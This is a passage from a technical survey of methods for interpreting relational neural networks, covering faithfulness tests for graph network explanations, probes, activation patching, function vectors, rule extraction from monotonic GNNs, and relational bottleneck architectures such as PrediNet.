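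A more basic problem is that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change the result of some common tests of necessity, because they delete either the whole explanation at once or a random share of its edges. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on a test that deletes a random share rose from 18 to 21 out of 100. The score on their own test, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34, as it should when an explanation contains more irrelevant edges.

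A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. If a graph network never maps two different inputs to the same internal state, every part of the input has some effect on the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of such a network's output is then the entire input graph. The same reasoning would apply to a Relation Network if its sum stores the whole scene and f lets every detail affect the answer slightly. A useful explanation of such a module has to leave out some parts of the input that affected the answer.

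### Networks that explain themselves

Self-explaining graph networks are meant to avoid these difficulties. One part of the network selects some of the objects or edges, and a second part answers from that selection, which serves as the explanation. An early test by Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found problems in these networks and in the measures of faithfulness.

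In a 2025 study by Azzolin and colleagues, a design called GSAT had 100% accuracy on one artificial task but a faithfulness of 35 out of 100. On a set of molecules, its accuracy was 79% and its faithfulness was 27. One obvious fix is to set the scores of unselected edges to exactly zero, so that no information about them can get through. This raised the faithfulness of another design, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on both tasks without reducing its accuracy. But on a different artificial task, it cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% and also lowered its faithfulness.

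Selection can mislead even without such leaks. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both irrelevant to the answer. The first part of the network can count the colours itself, then select the violet node for "yes" and the green one for "no". The second part only has to read this code. The answers are all correct, but the explanation is an irrelevant node. They prove that for five existing designs, no other solution scores better on the training objective.

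Azzolin and colleagues then deliberately trained three designs on four tasks to use such codes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations closely matched the planted ones, and accuracy usually stayed about the same. The team used these explanations, which they knew were false, to evaluate tests meant to detect false explanations. Several tests did badly, and two rejected none of one network's false explanations on the colour task. The team's own test keeps the explanation, restores various portions of the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if the answer ever changes. It rejected between 48% and 100% of the false explanations, depending on the network and task. It can also reject good explanations, because a partial graph may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

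The same problem appears without any deliberate manipulation. The last column shows what the explanations typically highlighted after ordinary training.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, majority colour | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, handwritten digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| GSAT, handwritten digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
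| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

So these networks sometimes give good explanations, but their design doesn't guarantee it. The last row shows that passing the test isn't enough, since an explanation that includes everything can never fail it. A heatmap of a Relation Network doesn't have this particular loophole, because the network never uses the heatmap to produce its answer.

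### The same pair, a different relation

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can fail to show which relation a module computes. Two modules could have identical readout networks but different pair functions g. In one, g returns 1 when two objects are the same size, and in the other, g returns 1 when they are made of the same material. Both functions return 0 otherwise. If a scene contains a large metal cylinder, a large metal cube and a small rubber sphere, both functions return 1 for the cylinder and the cube and 0 for the other two pairs. Removing pairs, masking them or propagating relevance back to them then gives the same scores in both modules.

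Heatmaps for a size comparison and a material comparison might differ a little, for instance if material depends on reflections and size on outlines, but both should highlight the cylinder and the cube. Attribution can better distinguish the two comparisons when the input is a table of properties, because it can then assign the score to the size column or the material column. It still wouldn't distinguish "same size" from "larger than", since both use the size column.

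Telling the two modules apart requires changing the scene and observing the effect. If the cube becomes rubber but stays the same size, the first module still returns 1 for the cube-cylinder pair, while the second returns 0.

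## Changing internal activations to test what they represent

Distinguishing a size comparison from a material comparison required changing the scene. One can also keep the scene fixed, change the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and see how the answer changes. This tests claims about particular activations, such as the claim that one represents whether two shapes match.

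### Reading a relation with a probe

Such claims often come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To probe the pair function g for "same shape", one collects relation vectors for many pairs, labels each pair "same" or "different", and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The trained network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

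High accuracy on new pairs means that the relation vectors contain enough information to tell whether the shapes match, but not that g compared them. If g only copied the two shapes into its output, a probe with hidden layers could compare them itself. A linear probe could not, because with two possible shapes, coded 0 and 1, a weighted sum and threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes for this kind of reason. They also recommend training a second probe on random labels, because if it does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy is very weak evidence.

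The network may also never use the information a probe reads from it, just as f ignored the brightness in an earlier example. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of probes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gives an example with artificial data, in which probes could read a property from the network well above chance even though it was random noise unrelated to the task.

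### Copying activations between two scenes

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the network finish computing its output.

Suppose a module must answer whether two objects have the same shape. Its pair function returns two numbers, the first 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and the second 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. The readout network f answers "same" if the first number is above 0.5 and ignores the second. Each scene has one pair, counted once, so the relation vector is also the pooled vector.

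| Scene | Vector | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: red cube and blue cube | (1, 0) | Same |
| 2: red cube and red sphere | (0, 1) | Different |
| Scene 1 with the first number from scene 2 | (0, 0) | Different |
| Scene 1 with the second number from scene 2 | (1, 1) | Same |

Probes could read both properties perfectly, but patching shows that only the shape match affects the answer.

Real networks rarely keep each property in its own position, so researchers often patch along a probe's direction, the direction in which its score rises fastest. This can make a module appear to use a property that it ignores. Suppose g mixes its two numbers with the matrix A from the earlier example, which turns (s, c) into (2s + c, s + c), and f answers "same" if the first number minus the second is above 0.5. Scene 1 now gives (2, 1) and scene 2 gives (1, 1). A perfect colour probe doubles the second number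 and subtracts the first, which gives 0 for scene 1 and 1 for scene 2, so its direction is (−1, 2). Moving scene 1 along that direction until the probe's score is 1 gives (1.8, 1.4). The readout network computes 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 and answers "different", as if the module used colour. But if both cubes were red, the vector would be (3, 2) and the answer would still be "same".

The patch failed because the colour probe's direction also changes the shape score. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem with amnesic probing, which deletes a probe's direction and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. The deletion can damage other information. Unchanged performance doesn't show that the network made no use of the deleted information either, because it may have a second copy.

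### Same and different in vision transformers

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) established this approach for visual relations. It used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with attention layers. The researchers took CLIP, already trained on 400 million images, and trained it further on two tasks with 6,400 pictures each. In the easier task, the model had to decide whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In the harder one, it saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether they had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The 256 possible objects combined 16 shapes with 16 colours. On new pictures, CLIP scored 99.3% on the easier task and 98.3% on the harder one.

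In roughly the first half of the network, patches mostly exchanged information with other patches of the same object, then increasingly drew on the other objects. Lepori and colleagues called these the perceptual and relational stages. In the early layers, they could copy one object's colour into another without changing its shape, and the network's answer changed accordingly. Copying from the wrong object did not change the answer in this way.

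For the harder task, the model has to judge each pair before it can compare the two judgements. A linear probe could read these intermediate judgements almost perfectly from about layer 5 of 12 onwards. When Lepori and colleagues added the probe's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair at layer 5, the model reliably treated the pair as different. This mostly stopped working in deeper layers, although the probe was as accurate as before. A probe alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of where the model uses the judgement.

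These results are evidence against any general claim that learned relations resist interpretation. The direction at layer 5 follows a fixed rule across many combinations of objects, and changing it has the predicted effect, so it has a meaning. It also represents the relation between two particular objects, as one would hope of a relation vector.

But not every accurate model had such a direction. A transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images scored 93.4% on the harder task, yet the same intervention worked much less well. CLIP's comparison was also only partly abstract. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with invented activations, CLIP compared the objects well if each invented activation was the sum of two real ones, but not if the activations were random.

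Even a clear account of a model's internal processing was a poor guide to its reliability. DINOv2, another pretrained transformer, showed both stages and had working "same" and "different" directions. On realistic pictures of objects on a table, it still went through both stages but scored 48.0% on the easier task, no better than guessing, while CLIP scored 93.9%.

### Objects and relations in vision-language models

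Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues studied models that take pictures and text in *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026). The model sees two sample pictures with the same made-up name and must choose which of two other pictures also has that name. For example, if both samples have a small-large-small pattern, one option repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the samples' objects in a different pattern. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 always chose the picture with the matching relation, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 32% of the time.

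Minegishi and colleagues measured how similar the activations for the four pictures were at each layer of open models. In the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, early layers grouped pictures by their objects, but grouping by relation became dominant about 30% of the way through. This shift never happened in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, whose choices were at chance.

They then patched the heads of Gemma-4-26B one at a time. (Heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) The two runs had the same options in opposite positions, so that the relational match was A in one and B in the other. A few heads had most of the effect. Some pushed the model towards the relational match and others towards the familiar objects. Setting the strongest relational heads to zero had these effects:

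| Heads set to zero | Relational choices, direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100% |

The three heads are clearly needed for direct answers, but it is less clear that they represent the relation. Swapping the options changes the correct letter, so a head that only passes on the letter "A" would also stand out in this test. The strongest head is in one of the last layers, where one would expect such a head. The 50% figure is also ambiguous. If the heads for familiar objects had determined the answers, the model should have chosen the relational match less than half the time. Always answering with the same letter would give exactly 50%, because each trial appeared in both orders.

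The last column shows a case that this account does not explain. When the model reasoned in words, it reached the right answer without these three heads, and Minegishi and colleagues do not establish how. Anyone who monitored only those heads would miss the process that produced the answer.

The same kind of ablation also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, more than removing three random heads did. This suggests that the targeted heads matter beyond the original task. Random heads are a weak comparison, though, since most heads had almost no effect in the patching test.

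### Function vectors

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, tried to control which relation a model looks for. They showed OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B pictures of six objects, named one object, and had the model name another that was related to it. The prompt didn't state the relation, so the model had to infer it from four examples. In all four, for instance, the answer might be the object above the named one.

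To find heads that carry this information, Fu and colleagues replaced the examples with uninformative ones. They then set one head's output to its average over prompts about "above" and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added up the average outputs of the ten heads that raised this probability most to get a function vector for "above". Finally, they removed the examples and added the vector to the model's activations in a middle layer.

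For objects that had not appeared before, Qwen3-VL was right 21.3% of the time with examples and 23.3% with the function vector. Naming one of the other five objects at random would give 20%. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the vector on 1,000 further questions, leaving the model unchanged, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. The model must therefore have already been able to find the right object when given a suitable vector. But the adjusted vector need not resemble anything the model normally uses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between what a model already uses and what further training could make it use.

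A function vector also differs from a relation vector because it is an average over many pictures, so it can't record how two objects in a particular picture are related. It is closer to the Relation Network's question vector, which affects what relations g computes.

Fu and colleagues also combined their vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They used one example to set the weight of each vector. Qwen3-VL was right 45.1% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 28.7% when it had four examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the vectors can be combined, but "inside" or "same colour as" would be a harder test, because "above left" is a mixture of two relations that Fu and colleagues had already extracted.

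### Relations nobody thought to test

In all three studies, the researchers looked for relations that they had named in advance and built into the pictures. A probe needs labels, so it can't discover a relation that nobody has labelled. If a module relied on an unnamed mixture of size and position, a probe for "same size" might still be accurate, and patching might even change some answers in the expected direction.

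Results for one relation may not carry over to another. Minegishi and colleagues also tried a version in which the samples shared only the number of objects, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 100% to 82.5%. They did not check whether the relational heads in the open models also handled number. Even a single task can involve several mechanisms. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit (a part of the network that performs a task) found on one variant of a task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. Averaging patching effects can hide such differences.

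Several explanations can also pass the same intervention test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two different algorithms for their tiny network, which computes whether exactly one input is on, and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They then swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the answers changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed without error, in a total of 159 different placements. This matters to someone who wants to know which relation the network computes, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

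### Testing a Relation Network

Both methods would work on a Relation Network, and the version that receives a table of shapes is the best one to start with. The table shows exactly which shapes match in size, so one could train a linear probe to detect those matches from the 256 numbers in each relation vector. In a scene of ten shapes, changing one shape alters only the 19 of 100 ordered pairs that include it.

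Suppose a large cube is the only shape that matches a large cylinder in size, and the module correctly answers that the cylinder has a match. One could make the cube small in a second scene, copy the relation vectors for both orderings of the cube and cylinder from that scene into the first, and run f on the new sum. If those vectors encode whether the two shapes match, the answer should change to "no". But they might instead encode the two sizes, which f then compares. Copying the vectors from a third scene, where both shapes are small, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the vectors encode only the match, the answer should stay "yes".

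For pictures, one would have to copy every pair of cells that joins the two shapes. Copying has an advantage over removing pairs here, because the new sum is closer to those f was trained on.

The test has to change only part of the pooled vector. The readout network receives nothing but this vector, so copying all of it from another scene would just produce that scene's answer. If the module counts matches, for instance, there may be a direction that stands for one more match, and adding it twice should raise the count by two. This test doesn't depend on how g divides a score between the two orders of a pair.

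None of the studies above tested a Relation Network in this way. The nearest work is on other graph networks. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) used probes to look for properties of whole graphs. In *MINAR* (2026), He, Jenne and colleagues adapted a faster, approximate form of patching to graph networks, for what they believe was the first automated search for circuits in one. If they are right, nobody had run such a search on a Relation Network by early 2026, though someone may have tried simpler probes or patches by hand.

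He and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest distance from one node to the others. Of its 18,240 internal connections, the method picked out the 10 that carry out a standard algorithm for the task. This was an easy case, because a penalty during training had pushed unnecessary weights towards zero and earlier theory had predicted those 10. Ranking the connections by weight size, without patching, found the same circuit.

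## Networks whose aggregation can be written as logical rules

Interventions test one claim about a trained network at a time. If a network's weights and pooling meet certain conditions, researchers can instead describe everything it does with logical rules and prove those rules correct.

A logical rule has conditions and a conclusion, as in "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". Datalog is a standard language for such rules, and its basic form does not include negation ("not"). The networks in this section take a knowledge graph, a collection of facts such as "Ana is a parent of Ben", and predict facts missing from it.

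A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network gives the rule's conclusion wherever the conditions hold. A set of rules is complete if it produces every conclusion the network gives. A set that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network. A rule can be sound for a network even if it is false in the world. For example, if a network labels everyone a grandparent, then "if x owns a bicycle, x is a grandparent" is sound for it.

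### One layer by hand

Suppose a graph network with one layer decides who at a university is a professor. S(x) is 1 if x is on the staff, D(y) is 1 if y is a doctoral student, and both are 0 otherwise. The network computes

score(x) = max(0, S(x) + Σ D(y) − 1)

where the sum runs over the people x advises. It labels x a professor if the score is at least 1. The relation vector here is a single number, D(y), which the pair function copies from the advisee.

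| Person | On the staff | Doctoral students advised | Score with a sum | Score with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two rules are equivalent to the version with a sum:

- If x is on the staff and advises a doctoral student, x is a professor.
- If x advises two different doctoral students, x is a professor.

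With a maximum, only the first rule is sound, because a maximum can't count.

This network is monotonic, which means that new facts never remove a conclusion. A new fact can change S or D from 0 to 1, or it can add a link, which puts another number into the pool. None of the pooled numbers is negative, so neither change can lower the sum or the maximum. The weights (all 1 here) aren't negative either, so they can't turn an increase into a decrease. Adding the constant −1 and replacing negative values with zero never reverse the order of two scores, so the new score is at least as high as the old one. The same argument applies at every layer of a deeper network, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

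We can write the network's behaviour as rules because it is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never lowers a score. For any conclusion the network gives, we can list the facts that contributed to it and replace the names with variables. Wherever the same pattern of facts occurs in another graph, the corresponding conclusion scores at least as high, so the pattern is the condition of a sound rule.

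In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that each monotonic network of this type, with sum or maximum pooling, is equivalent to a finite set of rules, even though a sum can include any number of neighbours. In the example, two doctoral students always give a score of at least 1, so a third can't change the label, and the network could stop adding after two. A similar calculation, based on the smallest contribution a neighbour can make, caps the number of neighbours each layer needs to add, which is why the set of rules is finite.

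A single rule is easy to check. We build the smallest graphs that satisfy its conditions, including those where one person fills two roles, and run the network on them. If the second rule above left out "different", Dan would be a counterexample, because his one student could fill both roles. If the network outputs the rule's conclusion on all of these small graphs, monotonicity guarantees that it will do so on graphs of any size that satisfy the conditions. No number of tests could give the same guarantee for the earlier claim that a module counts.

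*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (2022) introduced monotonic graph networks. According to Tena Cucala and colleagues, the original version, which used maximum pooling, completed knowledge graphs about as well as other recent methods. The conditions in the rules can only branch outwards from x like a tree, so they can't require two of x's advisees to share a second adviser. The network also applies its rules only once, so it can't trace ancestors through an unlimited number of generations.

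### Ordinary networks and their missing rules

Most graph networks have negative weights. Suppose the network above also subtracts 0.1 for every undergraduate x advises. Someone with ten doctoral students and no undergraduates scores 9, but adding 81 undergraduates lowers the score to 0.9. So the rule "if x advises ten different doctoral students, x is a professor" is unsound. Adding more conditions to the rule doesn't help, because enough undergraduates can outweigh any of them. No Datalog rule with the conclusion "professor" is sound for this network.

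Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, extended this argument to networks with several layers. They searched for a pattern of labels and links whose overall effect on an output is negative, then repeated the pattern until it outweighed everything else. In every network they trained in the ordinary way, they found such a pattern for every output, so none of the networks had any sound rules.

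They also trained networks in which they set negative weights to zero after every training step. For some datasets, they applied known rules to an existing graph and added the results, so they knew which rules a network should learn.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules with two conditions, no negative weights | Share of the known rules that are sound |
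|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet with simple rules | 98.87% | 98.75% | 3,095 | 100% |
| WordNet with many more results of simple rules | 99.66% | 99.67% | 2,348 | 98% |
| WordNet benchmark | 94.0% | 95.18% | 681 | Rules unknown |
| NELL benchmark | 60.4% | 91.94% | 3,300 | Rules unknown |
| WordNet, some rules with "not" | 89.0% | 66.87% | 3,042 | 52% |
| WordNet, a harder mix with "not" | 83.32% | 62.74% | 4,905 | 50% |

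(WordNet is a database of English words, and NELL is a collection of facts from the web. The last column leaves out the rules with "not".)

The restriction barely reduced accuracy on the simple rules. The gain on NELL is probably exaggerated, because Morris and colleagues had few usable examples for setting the score at which a network's answer counts as yes. In the last two rows, where the rules contain "not", the monotonic network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, on tests where guessing would get about half right. Such a rule's conclusion stops holding when a certain fact is added, and a monotonic network can't reproduce that.

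A compromise is to remove only enough small weights to make a chosen share of the outputs monotonic. For the first dataset with "not", the mildest version lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.48%, and none of the rules that generated the data became sound. Making at least half the outputs monotonic lowered accuracy to 69.59% and made 30% of those rules sound.

A network can reach 99.66% accuracy with no sound rules because a single exception on any possible graph makes a rule unsound, and the exceptions may need far more links than real data contain. These networks may therefore still usually follow the rules, but the result shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee they will do so for an object with an unusually large number of links.

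### Grandparents and averages

The networks of 2024 could predict a link between two objects only if some other fact already linked them. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed this limit. After the last layer, a scoring function takes the numbers of any two objects, as a pair function would, and scores each possible link between them. Several popular scoring functions become monotonic if their weights can't be negative. Scoring functions that measure a distance never become monotonic, because raising one object's numbers can move it away from the other.

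This design has trouble with the grandparent rule because it summarises x and z separately before comparing them. With maximum pooling, the summaries can record that x has a child and that z has a parent, but not that these are the same person. Morris and colleagues proved that a rule of this form can be sound for the network only if a looser rule is sound too, such as "if x has a child and z has a parent, x is a grandparent of z". A network that always follows the correct rule will therefore also make wrong predictions.

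With maximum pooling, the restriction lowered accuracy on the rule-based datasets by 2 to 6 points for three of the scoring functions and by 17 to 24 points for the fourth. The fourth function also gave the most extreme result on NELL, where 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound. The network found every true link, but its accuracy was only 53.24% because it classified nearly every candidate link as true. A long list of sound rules can therefore indicate that a network predicts too many links.

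Averaging is harder to describe with rules than a sum or a maximum, even without negative weights. Suppose a network labels x a professor if at least half of x's advisees are doctoral students. Someone whose only advisee is a doctoral student qualifies, but adding two undergraduates reduces the share to a third, and the network no longer applies the label. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, point out that first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all", can't express "at least half". Some averaging networks therefore have no equivalent set of rules even in this richer language.

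They also proved that, within a broad class of monotonic rules, every sound rule for such a network reduces to very simple rules that mention only x's own labels and whether x has any link of a given kind. If a sound rule also requires a neighbour of x to be a doctoral student, adding enough unlabelled neighbours would dilute that student's contribution to almost nothing. The rule must still hold in that case, so the requirement is unnecessary.

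In the experiments, networks trained on simulated university data were 91.5% accurate. On average, each had two sound rules with no conditions, such as "everything is a publication". Morris and Horrocks attribute this rule to publications having no incoming links in the data. Test accuracy had not revealed the fault, which is a good reason to extract rules even when they explain little else. On another dataset, generated by rules of the form "if x is related to y, y is related to x", the networks were 100% accurate but had almost no sound rules.

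Morris and Horrocks can still produce a sound rule for any single prediction, but the rule comes close to repeating the input. It describes all the objects within reach of the network's layers and specifies that there are no others. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the method tried simpler rules first.

### What it means for a network to encode beliefs

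d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, give a general definition that covers these networks and many others. It has three parts:

- An encoding map i, which assigns each state of the network a set of possible worlds, meaning ways the facts could be.
- The set X of states in which the network settles. For a network that runs once from input to output, these are its input-output pairs.
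- A function Agg, which combines the sets of worlds into one. (It has nothing to do with pooling, despite its name, "aggregation function".)

The network's beliefs are then the set of worlds

M = Agg({i(x) : x in X})

A network encodes a set of statements if M contains exactly the worlds in which those statements are all true.

Their example network has two units, which stand for the statements A and B. Wherever the network starts, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means "true", the first state stands for the worlds where both statements are false, and the second for those where both are true. Taking these worlds together gives "A if and only if B". If Agg instead kept only the worlds common to both states, none would remain, and the same network would encode a contradiction.

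The encoding map can also be chosen badly. If a network has one settled state, and we map that state to the worlds where some arbitrary statements are true, the network encodes those statements. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him runs the word processor Wordstar, if we can freely choose what its states stand for. They conclude that the map must suit the data and the way the network learns, but nobody has yet found general conditions for this.

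Monotonic networks avoid the problem because people name the input and output facts before training. But the encoding map doesn't cover the numbers in between, so an equivalent set of rules gives meaning to the network's behaviour but not to its relation vectors. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that the hidden numbers can have meanings too. From tree-shaped rules that don't involve counting, they construct an equivalent network in which each hidden number is 1 if a particular condition holds and 0 otherwise, though nothing in ordinary training favours that version.

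The framework also allows for partial agreement, which strict soundness does not. Suppose a network gives three statements probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Its agreement with "the first two are true and the third is false" is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, where 1 is perfect agreement. A measure like this could distinguish a network that breaks a rule only on bizarre graphs from one that never follows it, but only if we can say how likely the bizarre graphs are.

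### What the restriction rules out

Monotonic networks can't express some simple questions about pictures. Adding a shape can't change the answer to "is there a red cube?" from yes to no, but it can do so for "are there more cubes than spheres?" Similarly, "exactly three" becomes false when a fourth match is added, so a monotonic network can express "at least three" but not "exactly three". The Relation Network of 2017 meets part of the monotonicity requirement, since its relation vectors contain no negative numbers and an extra pair can't lower their sum. But its readout network needs negative weights to stop answering "three" when there are four matches.

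The rule sets can also be enormous. If there are c kinds of link and δ possible labels, and the conditions reach d steps from x with a branching factor of f, Tena Cucala and colleagues bound the number of possible tree-shaped conditions without counting by

(c · 2^δ)^(f^d · (d + 1)!)

For one kind of link, two labels, two steps and a branching factor of two, this is 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. It's only an upper bound, but they present their procedure as proof that extraction is possible in principle. The 2024 and 2025 experiments on sum and maximum pooling searched only for rules with one or two conditions, and on the datasets with the most kinds of link, only for rules with one. The resulting lists of rules are sound but can miss the longer rules behind many predictions.

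All of these methods start from facts that people have already named. They could use the table of shapes from the CLEVR experiments once each property was turned into a yes-or-no label. Pictures don't provide such facts, so a network must first learn to detect cubes, for example. A rule about "cubes" can then be sound even if the learned label responds to something else.

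## Designs that make the learned relations readable

Some designs are meant to make a network's relations readable from the start. They restrict how the network can compare two objects, or they make it compute its answers from relations that people have already named.

### Comparison by inner product

Altabaa and Lafferty, who criticised the Relation Network because nothing in it forces a comparison, build one in by using inner products:

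r(x, y) = (φ₁(x) · ψ₁(y), …, φ_d(x) · ψ_d(y))

Each φ and ψ is a learned function that turns one object into a short list of numbers. The dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products, as in an attention layer. Suppose φ₁ and ψ₁ are the same function, which turns every red object into (1, 0) and every blue one into (0, 1). The first relation is then 1 for two objects of the same colour and 0 for two of different colours. In a strict "relational bottleneck", later layers receive only these comparisons.

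The formula makes a relation easier to study because each φ takes a single object. Altabaa and Lafferty's hardest test uses the card game Set, whose 81 cards differ in colour, number, shape and fill. A person can learn what one relation compares by running φ on 81 cards instead of a pair function on 3,240 pairs.

Three cards form a "set" if, for each attribute, they are all alike or all different. The network had to decide whether five cards contained a set, and the test used sets that were not in its training data. It compared the cards using 16 inner products per pair, then matched learned templates against the comparisons within each group of three. It was right 97.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The next best design, a graph attention network, scored 67.5%, and a Transformer scored 56.3%, although Altabaa and Lafferty used 1,600 training runs to look for good settings for the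 competing designs.

If the functions φ and ψ are the same, both orders of a pair give the same number, so the inner product can't represent an asymmetric relation such as "larger than". Using different functions removes this limit, but the inner product can then approximate any continuous function of two objects, so the formula no longer guarantees a comparison. On Set, the version with different functions fitted the training data but failed on new sets.

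Even when φ and ψ are the same, a network can still mix relations. If s (same shape) and c (same colour) are inner products, then so are s + c and 2s + c. Joining the shape and colour lists gives s + c, and multiplying the shape list by √2 before joining them gives 2s + c. The mixed pair function from the earlier example therefore satisfies the constraint exactly, and the templates can undo the mixing because they are weighted sums.

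Altabaa and Lafferty write that their learned relations correspond to the cards' four attributes. They support this with plots that reduce the outputs of six of the 16 functions to two dimensions. One function separates the cards by fill, another by number, and a third by both colour and shape. The plots of the relations themselves show only some separation. These plots are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than a probe's accuracy or an intervention. Altabaa and Lafferty had also already trained the image network to name each card's four attributes, so the relations did not have to discover them.

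### PrediNet

PrediNet subtracts instead of multiplying. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, give it 32 heads, each of which uses attention to pick two objects, e₁ and e₂, from a picture. Every head then computes the same 16 relations:

d = e₁W − e₂W

The learned matrix W turns each object into 16 numbers. If one of these measures size, the corresponding relation is positive when the first object is larger, negative when it is smaller, and zero when the sizes match. Each head also outputs the positions of its two objects, so a person can see which parts of the picture it compared.

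Each PrediNet output is the distance between two chosen objects along one column of W. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this gives the output a logical meaning that a Relation Network's outputs lack. They are right, but the same would be true of an untrained PrediNet with random weights. This meaning doesn't specify what the column measures, and the network can mix the columns without changing any answer.

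The design did very well on simple puzzles about shapes in a grid. The table gives the networks' accuracy on shapes made of six squares after training on shapes made of five.

| Task | Relation Network | Plain network | Attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects are the same | 73.2% | 96.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| The outer two of three in a line match | 70.8% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
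| The top object recurs in the bottom row | 61.6% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 98.5% |
| It recurs, and the other two differ from each other | 55.0% | 84.4% | 54.7% | 95.4% |
| Same or different colour and shape (four answers) | 43.9% | 66.9% | 96.9% | 97.8% |

The Relation Network scored lower than a plain network on every task, the reverse of the 2017 result. Its scores may partly reflect this setup, which averaged the relation vectors instead of adding them. PrediNet's advantage did not extend to Set, where it scored 51.3% in Altabaa and Lafferty's test. They gave it only four heads to compare five cards, which make ten pairs.

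To find out what the relations stood for, Shanahan and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual heads on the colour-and-shape task. Some heads placed differences in colour and in shape along separate axes, but the combined output of all the heads showed no clear pattern. They also exported the relations of a smaller PrediNet to the logic programming language Prolog and asked which relations had a small value between one object and any other. Prolog returned four answers, but the researchers write that "we lack any intuitive understanding" of what those relations meant.

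### Answering through written relations

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, take the names of relations from ordinary language. Their method uses an existing vision-language model and needs no further training. Given a picture and a question, the model writes up to five triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as (pancake, is on, plate), and rates the importance of each from 0 to 1. It then answers from the triplets without the picture. For each triplet separately, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, and combines the results:

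p(word) ∝ Πₖ p(word | tripletₖ, question)^wₖ

Yamaguchi and Nishida compute the weights w by applying a softmax to the importance ratings, so the weights sum to one but differ much less than the ratings do. A triplet rated 1 gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one rated 0. If one triplet is rated 1 and four are rated 0, the first gets 40% of the weight and each of the others still gets 15%.

To test whether the answers depend on the triplets, they swapped in triplets from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, or random ones from other questions. These are the accuracies on GQA, a set of questions about photographs:

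| Model | Direct answer from the picture | Own triplets | Gemini's triplets | Random triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7% | 55.0% | 59.3% | 12.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 44.2% | 17.4% | 21.3% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.4% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 11.8% |

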